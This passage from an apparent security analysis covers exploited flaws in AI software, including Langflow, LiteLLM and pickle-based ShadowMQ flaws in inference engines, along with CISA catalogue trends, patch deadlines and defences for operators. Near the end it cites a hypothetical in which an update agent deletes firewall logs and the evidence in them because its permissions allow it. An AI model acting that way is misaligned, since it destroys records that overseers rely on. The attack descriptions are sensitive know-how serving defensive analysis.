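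| Unsafe handling of stored objects | None | None | None | 0 |

The table contains ten different flaws. Two Langflow flaws appear twice because they let strangers both bypass the login and reach a function that ran their code. None of the ten depends on a model's output.

The newest entry is a path traversal flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for marking up medical images to train AI models. In path traversal, a caller supplies a file name that points to another folder, and the program follows it. According to Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026), an attacker can use this flaw to run code on versions before 0.8.6. CISA listed it on 23 November.

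Exploited software in general has similar weaknesses. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025) ranks operating-system command injection first, with 20 flaws, and missing authentication fourth, with 11. Memory-handling errors rank second and third but are absent from the AI entries, as expected for three products written largely in Python, which manages memory automatically. The AI entries therefore look much like those of any web application that runs users' code.

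### One entry in 2025, at least nine in 2026

CISA added 324 flaws to the catalogue between 1 January and 27 November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). It had added 245 in the whole of 2025, a total that SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* also gives. Dividing the AI entries by these totals gives their share:

| Products included | 2025 | 2026, to 27 November |
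|---|---|---|
| AI products only | 1 of 245 (0.4%) | 9 of 324 (2.8%) |
| AI products, n8n, Kestra and Starlette | 1 of 245 (0.4%) | 12 of 324 (3.7%) |

The second row adds two workflow tools that people often use to build AI applications, and the web framework beneath LiteLLM. The choice of rule can change the count considerably. Of the seven flaws in eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), three count as AI infrastructure under the broader rule, but only the LiteLLM flaw does under the narrower one.

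The figure of nine is a minimum. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* also includes GPUStack, MLflow and Ray, which all qualify as AI software, and the notebook tool Marimo, which might. However, the tracker also covers exploited flaws outside CISA's catalogue, so these four may not have KEV listings. If each had one listing in 2026, the broadest share would be 16 of 324, or 4.9%.

The rise from one entry to nine is much steeper than the growth of the whole catalogue, which KBY put at 45% after comparing the same part of each year. But eight of the nine new AI entries are in Langflow or LiteLLM, so the figures are weak evidence about AI products in general. They also partly reflect the quality of fixes, because when a fix misses one route to a dangerous function, that route can get its own CVE and KEV entry, as happened with Langflow.

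Other software makers also produce repeat entries in this way. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes a login bypass in N-able's N-central, a product for managing other companies' computers. N-able issued a second fix because its first was incomplete, and both flaws are now in the catalogue.

Langflow's five entries in 2026 equal KBY's count for Microsoft Office, which has far more users. KBY does not list Langflow among the products with five entries, possibly because some of Langflow's flaws appear in the catalogue under a different vendor or product name.

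CISA's catalogue was already growing before most of the AI entries appeared. The threat-intelligence firm Cyble counted 187 additions in 2023 and 185 in 2024, compared with 245 in 2025. The number of vendors also rose, from 92 to 123 in KBY's comparison. Part of the rise in AI entries may therefore reflect a general shift by attackers, or the people who report attacks, towards products they used to ignore.

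### Features that run code by design

An agent-building framework has to run the workflows its users assemble, and a gateway may have to start a tool's server before connecting to it. Running supplied code is then an intended function of the product, and security depends on who can supply the code and what it can reach. Five of the six entries in the table's code-execution row involve such features. LiteLLM's SQL injection does not, because nobody intended callers to send database commands.

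The same danger exists in software that did not start out as an AI product. n8n lets users add short formulas, called expressions, to a workflow, and the server evaluates them as the workflow runs. n8n did not restrict this evaluation enough, so an attacker with an account could run any code with n8n's own privileges. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Actively Exploited n8n RCE Bug as 24,700 Instances Remain Exposed* (2026) reports that the developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-68613, in December 2025 and that CISA listed it as actively exploited the following March. In the meantime, Pillar Security found another critical flaw in the same evaluation system.

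n8n's developers could not simply remove expressions, because users' workflows depend on them. They had to separate harmless expressions from dangerous ones, which is harder than switching off an unwanted feature. Langflow's developers faced the same problem with their public workflows. Wiz expects it to recur in any tool that tests an MCP connection by starting whatever command the user has entered.

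### Defaults that let strangers in

A dangerous feature does more harm when it is open by default. Wiz writes that most AI tools ship without authentication and names Marimo, Flowise, Langflow, Ollama, ChromaDB and Milvus. But more than 90% of the exposed Langflow and Flowise servers in Intruder's scan required a login. Many operators evidently change the default or run a version with a safer one, so Wiz's list is a better guide to the default settings than to how people run these tools.

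Langflow's automatic login turned a limited flaw into a serious one. The attack by DeepSeek's model failed on a server whose owner had switched automatic login off.

In Windmill, an open-source platform for running scripts and workflows, the default had the opposite effect and limited the damage. Windmill's developers had made the same kind of programming mistake as MONAI Label's, and the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-29059, lets an attacker read files from the server through path traversal without logging in. The most valuable target is a secret that gives its holder full administrative control and the ability to run code. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Windmill Flaw to Read Arbitrary Server Files Without Authentication* (2026) explains that Windmill does not set this secret by default. On a standalone server where nobody has set it, the attacker can read files but cannot use the secret to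 take control.

### ShadowMQ: one unsafe pattern in several inference engines

Developers can also import a weakness along with other people's code. In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) traced one unsafe pattern through several inference engines, the programs that run trained models and answer requests. Lumelsky works for Oligo, which sells software that detects attacks on running applications.

Large models often run across several processes or machines, which have to exchange data. The affected engines did this with ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs, and pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickled object contains instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can run any code, so loading one is safe only if it comes from a trusted sender.

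ZeroMQ's Python library has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. The engines used this function, or something very close to it, on unauthenticated network connections. Anyone who could reach such a connection could send an object containing code, and the engine would run it. In the table's terms, this combines unsafe handling of stored objects with missing authentication.

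In 2024, Oligo first noticed the pattern in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Oligo then found nearly the same code elsewhere. The table combines Lumelsky's timeline with details of the fixes from The Hacker News.

| Software | Flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data (October 2024) |
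| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default but did not repair the old one (May 2025) |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that messages come from someone with a shared key (version 0.18.2) |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with a safer format (June 2025) |
| SGLang | No CVE given | Incomplete fixes by November 2025 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No CVE given | Unpatched in November 2025 |

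The evidence of copying is very good for some of these projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed the same logic from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence that the flaw spread from Meta's code is weaker. Oligo first found the pattern there, and The Hacker News calls the Llama flaw the root cause, but Lumelsky does not point to a file that vLLM or NVIDIA took from Llama Stack. Their developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently, especially since, as Lumelsky notes, its documentation rarely warned about the danger.

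A fix in one project does not reach others with the same flaw. Someone who copies a file gets the code as it was that day, and the original project's security alerts do not mention the copy. vLLM's flaw was public in May 2025, but SGLang still had only partial fixes six months later. Lumelsky calls known flaws without a CVE "shadow vulnerabilities". CISA cannot add them to its catalogue, which requires a CVE number.

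Oligo demonstrated code execution on NVIDIA's and Modular's software, and four makers changed their products after its reports, so the flaws are well established. It is unclear how many systems are exposed. Oligo found thousands of open ZeroMQ connections on the internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers, but much other software uses ZeroMQ, so most of the connections may be unrelated to AI.

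Lumelsky reports no attacks either. A year later, 0dayNews' list of vendors with exploited flaws did not include vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA or Modular. Operators often keep the connections between an engine's processes on a private network, where outsiders cannot reach them. Attackers have also had easier targets in Langflow and LiteLLM. The flaw would be more useful to an intruder already inside such a network.

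### Evidence that some attackers look for AI software

Amazon's decoys provide the most direct evidence that attackers are singling out AI software, because they captured the instructions that sent ARTEX agents after exposed AI applications and their keys. The malware in LiteLLM's October release also searched for the login files of several AI assistants, a search that only someone interested in model access would have reason to add.

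Wiz points more to attackers' knowledge of the products. Intruders on its LiteLLM decoys knew the gateway's internal variable names and where it keeps its settings. On a Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder named after the settings folder that Anthropic's Claude Code creates. An administrator might easily overlook such a folder on a server used for AI work.

This knowledge shows preparation, but attackers also learn how particular non-AI products work. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said, for example, that attackers had targeted Windmill both directly and through the different address it has when it runs behind Nextcloud, a file-sharing platform. The hiding place is also weaker evidence than it seems. Wiz notes that recent supply-chain attackers have used the same trick, so the intruder may have taken the folder name from another attack.

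Searching for model keys is more specific to AI than searching for cloud passwords. Attackers might look for a cloud password on almost any server, but a thief who takes an OpenAI or Anthropic key wants to use a model or sell access to one. AI software is attractive because it stores these keys, but this doesn't show that attackers prefer it to a code repository or build system that contains the same keys.

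Amazon's count of attempts to exploit AI tools also grew about ninefold between the first and third quarters of 2026, far faster than its count for all other technologies. Few other sources compare AI software with anything else, so this is valuable evidence that attackers' interest is growing unusually fast. However, researchers disclosed many AI flaws in those months, and each gives scanners something new to try, so the rise could reflect a longer list of flaws as well as a stronger preference for AI.

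### Evidence that attackers hit whatever is exposed

Much of what intruders do on AI servers is what they would do on any server. Ryan Dewhurst of KEVIntel, which tracks exploited flaws, told The Hacker News that its sensors had recorded 137 attempts to exploit Langflow's CVE-2026-0770 since 27 June. Many of the attackers ran basic commands to see which account they had access to, or read the server's list of users. Others looked for Amazon credentials, copied environment variables or downloaded more malware. The environment variables could have included keys for AI models, but attackers routinely copy all of them on any server.

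Cryptocurrency mining needs a processor but not an AI model. Wiz lists the same mining proxy, a relay between infected machines and the service that pays for the mining, in attacks on both LangChain and Node-RED. Node-RED, unlike LangChain, is not an AI product, so whoever ran the proxy apparently wasn't targeting AI software specifically.

The same people often attack very different products. The attacker in Zhuhai who used an agent to attack Langflow also exploited known flaws in Apache Tomcat, a web server, and in VPN equipment, according to The Hacker News. The two addresses that tested GreyNoise's decoys for models had a similarly mixed history. CISA also catalogued the MONAI Label flaw alongside flaws in unrelated products. By 25 November it had added 15 flaws that week, and Infobae reports that three were in controllers for commercial refrigeration.

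AI software has also become very common. Wiz found self-hosted AI software in 90% of the cloud environments it monitors, although its customers are not typical of all organisations. Attackers who scan the whole internet will now find a good deal of AI software without targeting it. An AI share of 3% or even 5% among newly exploited flaws is therefore not obviously high.

The two sets of evidence are compatible because they describe different attackers and sometimes different stages of one attack. An attacker's scan may find a Langflow server simply because it is open, and the attacker may become interested in model keys only after getting in. The evidence supports the existence of both a specialised market for model access and a much older kind of attack on any machine that lets strangers run code. It does not show which causes more break-ins.

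### What the available counts leave out

KEVIntel recorded 137 attempts from 46 addresses. Some of those addresses may share an operator, so the number of attackers is unknown, as with the other Langflow decoys. More than half of the attempts came in the last seven days of the count, from only 20 addresses.

Comparing raw totals across products does not help much either. After CISA listed a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access product in October 2026, the security firm Previdian reported 108 attempts from 50 addresses, according to SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list*. These numbers are close to KEVIntel's for Langflow, but the two firms ran different decoys for different lengths of time, so we cannot infer from the similarity which product attackers preferred.

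In the Ivanti case, Volexity, another security firm, had also seen an intruder compromise a real, fully patched device. Most of the AI cases lack that kind of evidence. For Langflow and LiteLLM, most of the public detail comes from decoys, though the exceptions include Microsoft's LiteLLM investigation.

CISA's catalogue has gaps that probably make attacks on AI look rarer than they are. It lists each exploited flaw once, whether attackers used it once or on a thousand servers. LLMjacking through a stolen key or an open server never enters the catalogue, because the intruder needs no flaw. CISA also doesn't generally list flaws in hosted services that the provider fixes itself, because customers have nothing to install. Even if someone had exploited EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot, CISA might not have listed it. Many organisations use AI mainly through hosted services, so this gap could be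 large.

Changes in how attacks are detected and reported could also exaggerate the trend. VulnCheck began running Langflow decoys in 2026, and CISA opened its nomination form that May. Both made it easier to document attacks that might have gone unnoticed a year earlier. KBY warns that a sudden fall in additions to the catalogue could reflect a change in how CISA works, and the same caution applies to a rise.

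Most of this evidence comes from firms with a commercial interest, which are more likely to report attacks selectively than to invent them. Software makers have confirmed many of the underlying flaws by fixing them. But a firm that runs decoys for both AI and ordinary software can publish the sessions in which attackers searched for model keys and leave out the thousands in which they did nothing unusual.

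### What data would settle the question

Researchers could use matched decoys to test whether attackers prefer AI software. They would run LiteLLM and a comparable non-AI program, such as Windmill, on the same hosting services, with equally serious flaws and an equal chance of appearing in search engines. If intruders singled out AI software, they would reach the LiteLLM decoys sooner or in greater numbers. The researchers would have to group requests by operator, based on common tools, servers and timing, so that one busy scanner did not skew the result.

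A second set of decoys could test whether attackers are interested in the software itself or in what it stores. Each would run the same program, but some would hold realistic-looking keys to AI models and others only cloud or database passwords. Comparing which credentials intruders tried first, and how long they stayed, would show whether model keys change their behaviour. hrbrmstr's decoy credentials showed how quickly one thief tried to run a model, but could not show what the same thief would have done with other kinds of credentials.

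Amazon could make its comparison more informative by publishing the number of decoys and known flaws behind each quarter's total. Attempts per flaw and per decoy would show whether interest in AI software has grown faster than the number of ways to attack it.

The most useful figures would come from incident-response firms and insurers, which could report the share of confirmed break-ins that began in AI software and the share of their clients' internet-facing systems that run it. If 5% of those systems ran AI software and 20% of the break-ins began in it, attackers would be entering through it four times as often as its share of systems would predict. Investigators would then need to check whether weak default settings explained the difference, since attackers with no interest in AI would also break into the easiest servers first.

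## How quickly must a flaw be fixed, and which ones first?

The most urgent flaws are those that let a stranger take control of a server anyone on the internet can reach. Attackers may start using such a flaw within a day of the advisory, and its severity score doesn't reliably predict whether they will. A CISA directive of June 2026 gives US federal civilian agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and lets them put off many others. Private companies don't have to follow it, but they can use the same method to decide what to fix first.

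### Four questions that set the deadline

A Binding Operational Directive is an order that federal civilian agencies must obey. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline for each flaw on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does the attacker gain total control of the machine or only partial control?

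CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every CVE. Each agency must answer the exposure question itself, because the answer depends on its network. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists the deadline for all 16 combinations of answers in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

| Machine and flaw | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
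|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Exposed, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |

CISA rates CVE-2026-33017, the Langflow flaw that let strangers run code through a public workflow, as automatable and giving total control. Under these rules, an agency with an exposed Langflow server would have had three days to fix it, even before anyone reported an attack. For an internal server, the agency would have had 60 days, shortened to three once CISA listed the flaw.

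Deadlines are counted in calendar days. According to the newsletter ENKVA, the count starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on a machine, whichever comes first. An agency can gain time by taking the machine off the internet, because the deadline depends on whether the machine is exposed.

The check for intruders is necessary because an update doesn't remove someone who has already got in. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, CISA's guidance is that an agency should work out within two hours of a listing whether the check applies. The agency should then save evidence that would disappear when the machine is switched off, install the update, and produce a report within 72 hours. Saving evidence first matters for AI servers too. On Wiz's LiteLLM decoys, a cryptocurrency miner kept running in memory after the attackers had deleted its files, so a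 restart would have destroyed much of the evidence.

It can be hard to decide whether a server is exposed. runZero, which sells software for finding exposed machines, asks whether a server behind a firewall becomes exposed when someone discovers a flaw in the firewall. Langflow's CVE-2025-34291 raises a similar problem because the attack runs in the browser of a logged-in user who opens the attacker's web page, so in principle it can reach a server that outsiders cannot contact directly. An agency that treated such a server as unexposed could give itself 14 days to fix the flaw instead of three.

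### What changed from BOD 22-01

BOD 22-01 created the KEV catalogue in 2021 and required agencies to fix every flaw in it. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) lists standard deadlines of 14 days for recent flaws and six months for older ones. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that they faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

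BOD 26-04 also replaces BOD 19-02, which gave internet-facing systems 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. The new directive does not use the severity score directly to set deadlines. An unlisted flaw can now have a three-day deadline. A flaw with a critical score can wait for the next major upgrade if attackers cannot reach the machine or automate the attack and nobody is known to have exploited it.

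CISA had already set three-day deadlines for 31 KEV entries by the day it issued the directive. Tod Beardsley of runZero, who used to head CISA's vulnerability response section, writes that deadlines were usually two or three weeks but occasionally one or three days, for reasons CISA didn't explain. Agencies can now work out the deadline for themselves.

CERT/CC's table allows 14 days to fix a listed flaw that gives total control if the machine is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated. Tenable describes the three-day tier too broadly, saying it includes every listed flaw that gives total control, whether or not the machine is exposed.

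It is uncertain whether agencies can keep to these deadlines. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) says they are shorter than those of most mature companies. According to Tenable, CISA tested the method at a large agency and found that only 1% of cases (each being one flaw on one machine) needed a fix within three days, while more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single agency. A team that runs a few internet-facing AI servers could have a much larger share of urgent cases than an agency with thousands of office computers.

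Agencies have 180 days from 10 June, until 7 December 2026, to meet the full set of deadlines. CISA began giving three-day deadlines to AI flaws in the catalogue well before then.

### Four Langflow flaws, from advisory to deadline

The dates below show how long agencies had in practice. The 2026 deadlines come from copies of the KEV entries held by GCVE, Thrunt's *Langflow Origin Validation Error Vulnerability* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026).

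| Flaw | Advisory | First known exploitation | KEV listing | Federal deadline | Listing to deadline | Advisory to deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 7 April 2025 | By 5 May 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 26 May 2025 | 21 days | 49 days |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | 14 days | 22 days |
| CVE-2025-34291 | December 2025 | By 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 4 June 2026 | 14 days | About 6 months |
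| CVE-2026-55255 | 19 June 2026 | 25 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | 3 days | 21 days |

The time between CISA listing a flaw and its deadline for fixing it fell from 14 days in spring to three in July. But the time from advisory to deadline barely changed between CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2026-55255, because CISA took eight days to list the older flaw and 18 to list the newer one. In both cases, attackers had a working method at least two weeks before the deadline.

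CVE-2025-34291 is a more extreme example of the same problem. VulnCheck listed it as exploited 118 days before CISA added it to the KEV catalogue. A shorter deadline would have done little for an agency that waited for the KEV listing, since nearly all of the delay came before the listing. BOD 26-04 partly addresses this by also setting deadlines for unlisted flaws.

The three-day deadline for CVE-2026-55255 applies to exposed servers. Agencies must assess each machine's exposure themselves, according to NVD's copy of the entry, and an internal server would have had 14 days because CISA rates the flaw as not automatable. Deadlines can also differ within one batch of listings. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) describes six flaws that CISA added in August, two with a deadline of three days and four with a deadline of two weeks. One of the two with the shorter deadline was in NetScaler, a networking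 product that usually faces the internet, and an attacker could exploit it without logging in.

An agency could also meet a deadline without fixing the flaw. For CVE-2026-33017, CISA's addition to the CVE record linked to Langflow 1.8.2 as the patch, but that version was still vulnerable and no stable fix existed before the deadline. GCVE's copy shows that the National Vulnerability Database still listed 1.8.2 as the first safe version when it last updated the entry in June. A scanner that relied on this data would have reported that a server running 1.8.2 met the deadline, even though strangers could still take it over.

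A three-day deadline would have made this worse by giving an agency even less time to discover that the update didn't work. If a flaw has no fix, CISA's instructions do require the agency to apply other protections or stop using the product.

### Why the flaw with the higher score was less urgent

*Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) compares that flaw, which scored 9.9, with CVE-2026-33017, which scored 9.3. CVE-2026-33017 had been exploited thousands of times. Clark, Sysdig's head of threat research, had seen only one operator exploit CVE-2026-55255, on 25 June, and knew of no earlier case.

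CVE-2026-55255 lets a user run someone else's workflow by supplying its identifier. The attacker needs an account and the identifier, which contains 122 random bits and is practically impossible to guess. The operator instead requested a list of workflows from the server and used identifiers from it 20 seconds later. Clark advises treating any function that reveals identifiers as part of the flaw. The account may have been a smaller obstacle, because Langflow's automatic login, which the operator tried first, could give anyone a token.

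The operator sent only two requests using CVE-2026-55255. On the same day, they made about four rounds of attempts through CVE-2026-33017, each time trying to install another program, which never arrived. Clark says the operator favoured CVE-2026-33017 because it takes less effort, requiring neither an account nor another user's workflow.

This is a good explanation, but the totals are not a fair comparison because CVE-2026-33017 had been public for more than three months, while the advisory for CVE-2026-55255 was six days old. The operator's behaviour is better evidence, though it is only one operator, because they could use either flaw on the same server and spent most of their effort on one.

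The scores are not directly comparable either. MITRE's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) shows that the 9.9 uses CVSS version 3.1, whereas the 9.3 uses version 4.0. The National Vulnerability Database scores CVE-2026-33017 at 9.8 on version 3.1, so the two flaws originally differed by only 0.1.

That order then reversed. On 8 July the National Vulnerability Database gave CVE-2026-55255 a score of 8.4, as SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) records. The entry in SIRP's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) shows that the analysts had changed one answer, rating the attack's complexity as high instead of low. For this kind of flaw, the formula adds a number for the damage to a number for the ease of attack, multiplies the sum by 1.08 and rounds up:

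Low complexity: 1.08 × (5.97 + 3.11) = 9.81, rounded up to 9.9

High complexity: 1.08 × (5.97 + 1.78) = 8.37, rounded up to 8.4

The formula includes the 1.08 because the attacker crosses a security boundary, in this case from one user's workflows to another's. If the analysts had kept the complexity rating at low but decided the attack crossed no boundary, the score would have been 8.3. One judgement about how a product works can therefore move a flaw from near the top of the scale to below the critical range.

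A high score for CVE-2026-55255 makes sense on a hosted service that keeps each customer's code separate, because the flaw may be the only way to reach another customer's keys. Clark adds that the attack is hard to notice there, since the request looks normal apart from the identifier. The same score applies to both kinds of installation, but operators know which kind they run.

CISA's four questions separate the two flaws better than their original scores did. Before either flaw was listed in the catalogue, the deadline for fixing an exposed server would have been three days for CVE-2026-33017 and 14 days for CVE-2026-55255. The same deadlines would apply to an internal server after both were listed. The directive treats the flaws alike only when the server is exposed and both are in the catalogue. In that case, an operator with time to fix only one should fix CVE-2026-33017, unless they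 run a hosted service.

Another rating, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its estimate was about 96% for CVE-2026-33017 in November, according to GCVE, and about 0.5% for CVE-2026-55255 in July, according to SIRP. These estimates agree with Clark's ranking. But CISA had already confirmed exploitation of CVE-2026-55255 when SIRP recorded the 0.5% estimate, so even an EPSS score that low is a poor reason to ignore a KEV listing.

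### How fast are attackers and defenders in general?

VulnCheck reports that among the flaws it first identified in 2025 as exploited, about 29% had been attacked on or before the day their CVE was published, up from about 24% in 2024. It dates the first attack by the earliest evidence it can find. Only a small minority of all flaws are exploited, so the share of all new CVEs attacked this early is much lower.

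A CVE record can also be published later than the advisory. The advisory for CVE-2026-33017 had been in GitHub's public database since 17 March, but the CVE record appeared on 20 March, two days after the first attack on Sysdig's decoys. By VulnCheck's measure, attackers exploited the flaw before publication, although both they and defenders could already have read the advisory.

The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation, puts the median at 771 days for 2018 and a matter of hours for 2024. That time has probably fallen, but the size of the fall is doubtful. If the site groups flaws by year of disclosure, the 2024 median is too low because it omits flaws that attackers will first exploit years after disclosure, whereas most such cases from 2018 have had time to appear in the data. Researchers also run more decoys than they did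 in 2018 and notice attacks sooner.

Defenders are much slower. Tenable cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix was 43 days. If both figures describe the same flaws, the median must exclude those that were never fully fixed, because a median for all of them would require at least half to be fixed. The typical delay is therefore probably longer than 43 days.

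These 43 days run until a typical organisation fixes its last affected machine, so they can't be compared directly with the 20 hours that the fastest attacker took to reach Sysdig's decoys. Many servers escape attack for days or weeks after the first attempt elsewhere. One of VulnCheck's Langflow decoys ran a vulnerable version for up to eight days before an intruder got in. An operator who misses the first day therefore still has good reason to update on the second. Attackers were still using CVE-2025-3248 a year and a half after its fix.

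### Should an advisory explain how the attack works?

The advisory for CVE-2026-33017 included a complete working request, so the first attackers may have had little left to work out. Defenders could not use the advisory as quickly, because the stable release with the fix came 28 days later. The best argument for withholding such detail is that a working example helps attackers immediately, while many defenders can only wait for an update.

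Published details of the attack also helped defenders in this case. Without the public example, JFrog's researchers would have had to write their own attack to test Langflow 1.8.2, and users might have trusted that version for longer. To judge how urgent a flaw is, operators need to know what an attack requires. A notice that gave only the score of 9.9 for CVE-2026-55255 would have left out that an attacker needs an account and an identifier, which is the main reason the flaw is less urgent on most servers.

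Holding back the advisory's example would probably have stopped the least skilled attackers for a few days and had little effect on the others. Langflow is open source, and its developers merged the fix into the public code on 10 March, a week before the advisory appeared in GitHub's database. Anyone who compared the old and new code could have seen which function had changed. Srivastava had found the flaw by reading the code around an earlier fix, and language models make this kind of reading easier. The operator who used CVE-2026-55255 did not copy the advisory's example exactly, which suggests they understood the method well enough not to need it.

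A few days can still matter, and makers can publish some details of a flaw while withholding others. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, normally waits 30 days after a maker fixes a flaw before publishing the technical details. Similarly, an AI software maker could immediately publish the cause, the affected versions, what an attacker needs and any temporary protection, and leave out only the ready-made attack request. It could share that request privately with researchers willing to test the fix.

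This arrangement works only if a fixed version exists when the advisory appears. When Langflow's maintainers published their advisory, the fix was available only in development code, so a shorter advisory would have left operators exposed for the same 28 days. Releasing a stable version on the same day as the advisory would have helped operators more than any change to the advisory's wording.

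## What should people who run AI systems do?

An update removes one known flaw, but operators also need protection before an update exists and against attacks that use no flaw, such as a thief using a valid key. A small team should start by taking its AI servers off the open internet and putting spending limits on its keys. Both steps are fairly cheap, and together they would have stopped or limited five of the six attacks compared below.

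### Finding AI software and closing it to strangers

Some organisations run AI software, such as LiteLLM, only because another product includes it, so a useful inventory lists components as well as products. Developers' projects usually contain a file that records every installed package, including those that other packages require. For bought products, the operator can ask the maker for a software bill of materials, which lists each product's components. Either list can differ from what is running, so it helps to check it against the running programs and network traffic to model providers.

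Hosted services belong in the inventory too. Wiz found managed AI services in 81% of the cloud environments it monitors. Customers cannot update those services themselves, but they hold keys to them that a thief could use.

Keeping an inventory mainly takes staff time, and the inventory goes out of date whenever a developer tries a new tool. It doesn't stop attacks by itself, but an operator who had listed LiteLLM but not Starlette, the web framework beneath it, could easily have missed CISA's September listing of the Starlette flaw.

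The next step is to keep strangers from reaching these servers. Sysdig advises operators to put Langflow behind a firewall or a reverse proxy that requires a login. The proxy is a separate server that receives each request first and passes it on only if the caller has permission. Strangers then never reach LiteLLM's or Langflow's own login checks, several of which were faulty. This is somewhat inconvenient for remote staff, who need a private connection or another account.

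Operators of a public chatbot cannot require visitors to log in. In March, before a fixed version existed, Sysdig advised switching off public workflows or blocking the vulnerable endpoint. A more lasting defence is a small public web page that forwards only the visitor's message to a private Langflow server, because no visitor needs to send a workflow. This takes development work and does not protect against flaws like CVE-2025-34291, where the attack gets past the firewall through a logged-in user's browser.

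Wiz tells operators to treat any server that was reachable from the internet without a login as compromised. That goes further than the evidence, since a server can be scanned without being broken into, but it is a sensible rule for a server that held keys.

### Limiting what a thief can use

Each application should have its own key, with access only to the models it needs. Staff can then revoke one key without stopping the other applications, and trace an unexpected bill to the application that caused it. A gateway can set limits on the virtual keys it issues, but a thief who copies the provider's key can bypass those limits by calling the provider directly. The most important spending limit is therefore the one set in the provider account.

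Jet Night's supplier ran up charges of about $125,000 an hour. At that rate, a daily limit of $2,000 would stop a thief in about a minute, if the provider enforced it immediately. The limit would also stop the legitimate application, so a thief could cause an outage. Separate keys confine the outage to one application, and an alert at half the limit gives staff a chance to act if the extra use is their own.

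Keys that expire quickly also limit what a thief can do with them. An application proves its identity to a central service and receives a credential that lasts, say, an hour. After LiteLLM's October release, the attacker waited about four and a half hours before testing stolen Amazon credentials, and a one-hour credential would have expired by then. Other attackers are faster, and MeriTalk quotes John Harmon of Elastic, which sells detection software, as saying that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Expiring credentials also need a service to issue them, and if that service fails, every application that depends on it stops.

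A gateway needs to contact only its model providers, its database and a few tools, so a firewall can block outbound traffic to every other destination. With this restriction, the attackers' code on Sysdig's Langflow decoys would still have run, but it could not have sent its results out or downloaded more programs.

Attackers can get around such a list. On Wiz's LiteLLM decoys, attackers received the output of their commands in the gateway's reply, which no outbound filter would have blocked. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft address. In October the LiteLLM malware sent stolen data to a domain with LiteLLM's name in it. A list of exact addresses would have stopped that, but the malware also looked for further instructions on GitHub, which many development machines have to reach. Someone also has to maintain the list, and an agent that searches the web cannot work with a short one.

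**Isolation** matters most for software that runs code by design. Running Langflow in its own virtual machine, without administrator rights or unnecessary passwords, confines an intruder to what that machine can reach. A container uses fewer resources but is usually a weaker barrier, because it shares the core of the operating system with its host. Operators can also undo the isolation by giving the software control of Docker, as Kestra's installation file does. Isolation adds machines to maintain, and it cannot protect a database that the workflow needs.

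### Packages, agents and detection

Pinning means telling an installer to use one exact version of a package. A version tag is a weak pin, because whoever controls the project can point the tag at different code, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's tags. A stronger pin uses the file's cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the contents.

When staff do choose a newer version, they can wait before installing it. A one-day delay would have avoided the two LiteLLM attacks and Cline's unauthorised release. Waiting works only if somebody discovers the problem in that time, which would be less likely if everybody waited. Security firms that examine new packages without installing them partly offset this.

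For agents, the main control is a short list of tools with narrow permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical company whose update agent can write to any file. Someone asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs and the evidence in them because its permissions allow it. An agent that could only install approved patches could not delete the logs, however anyone worded the request.

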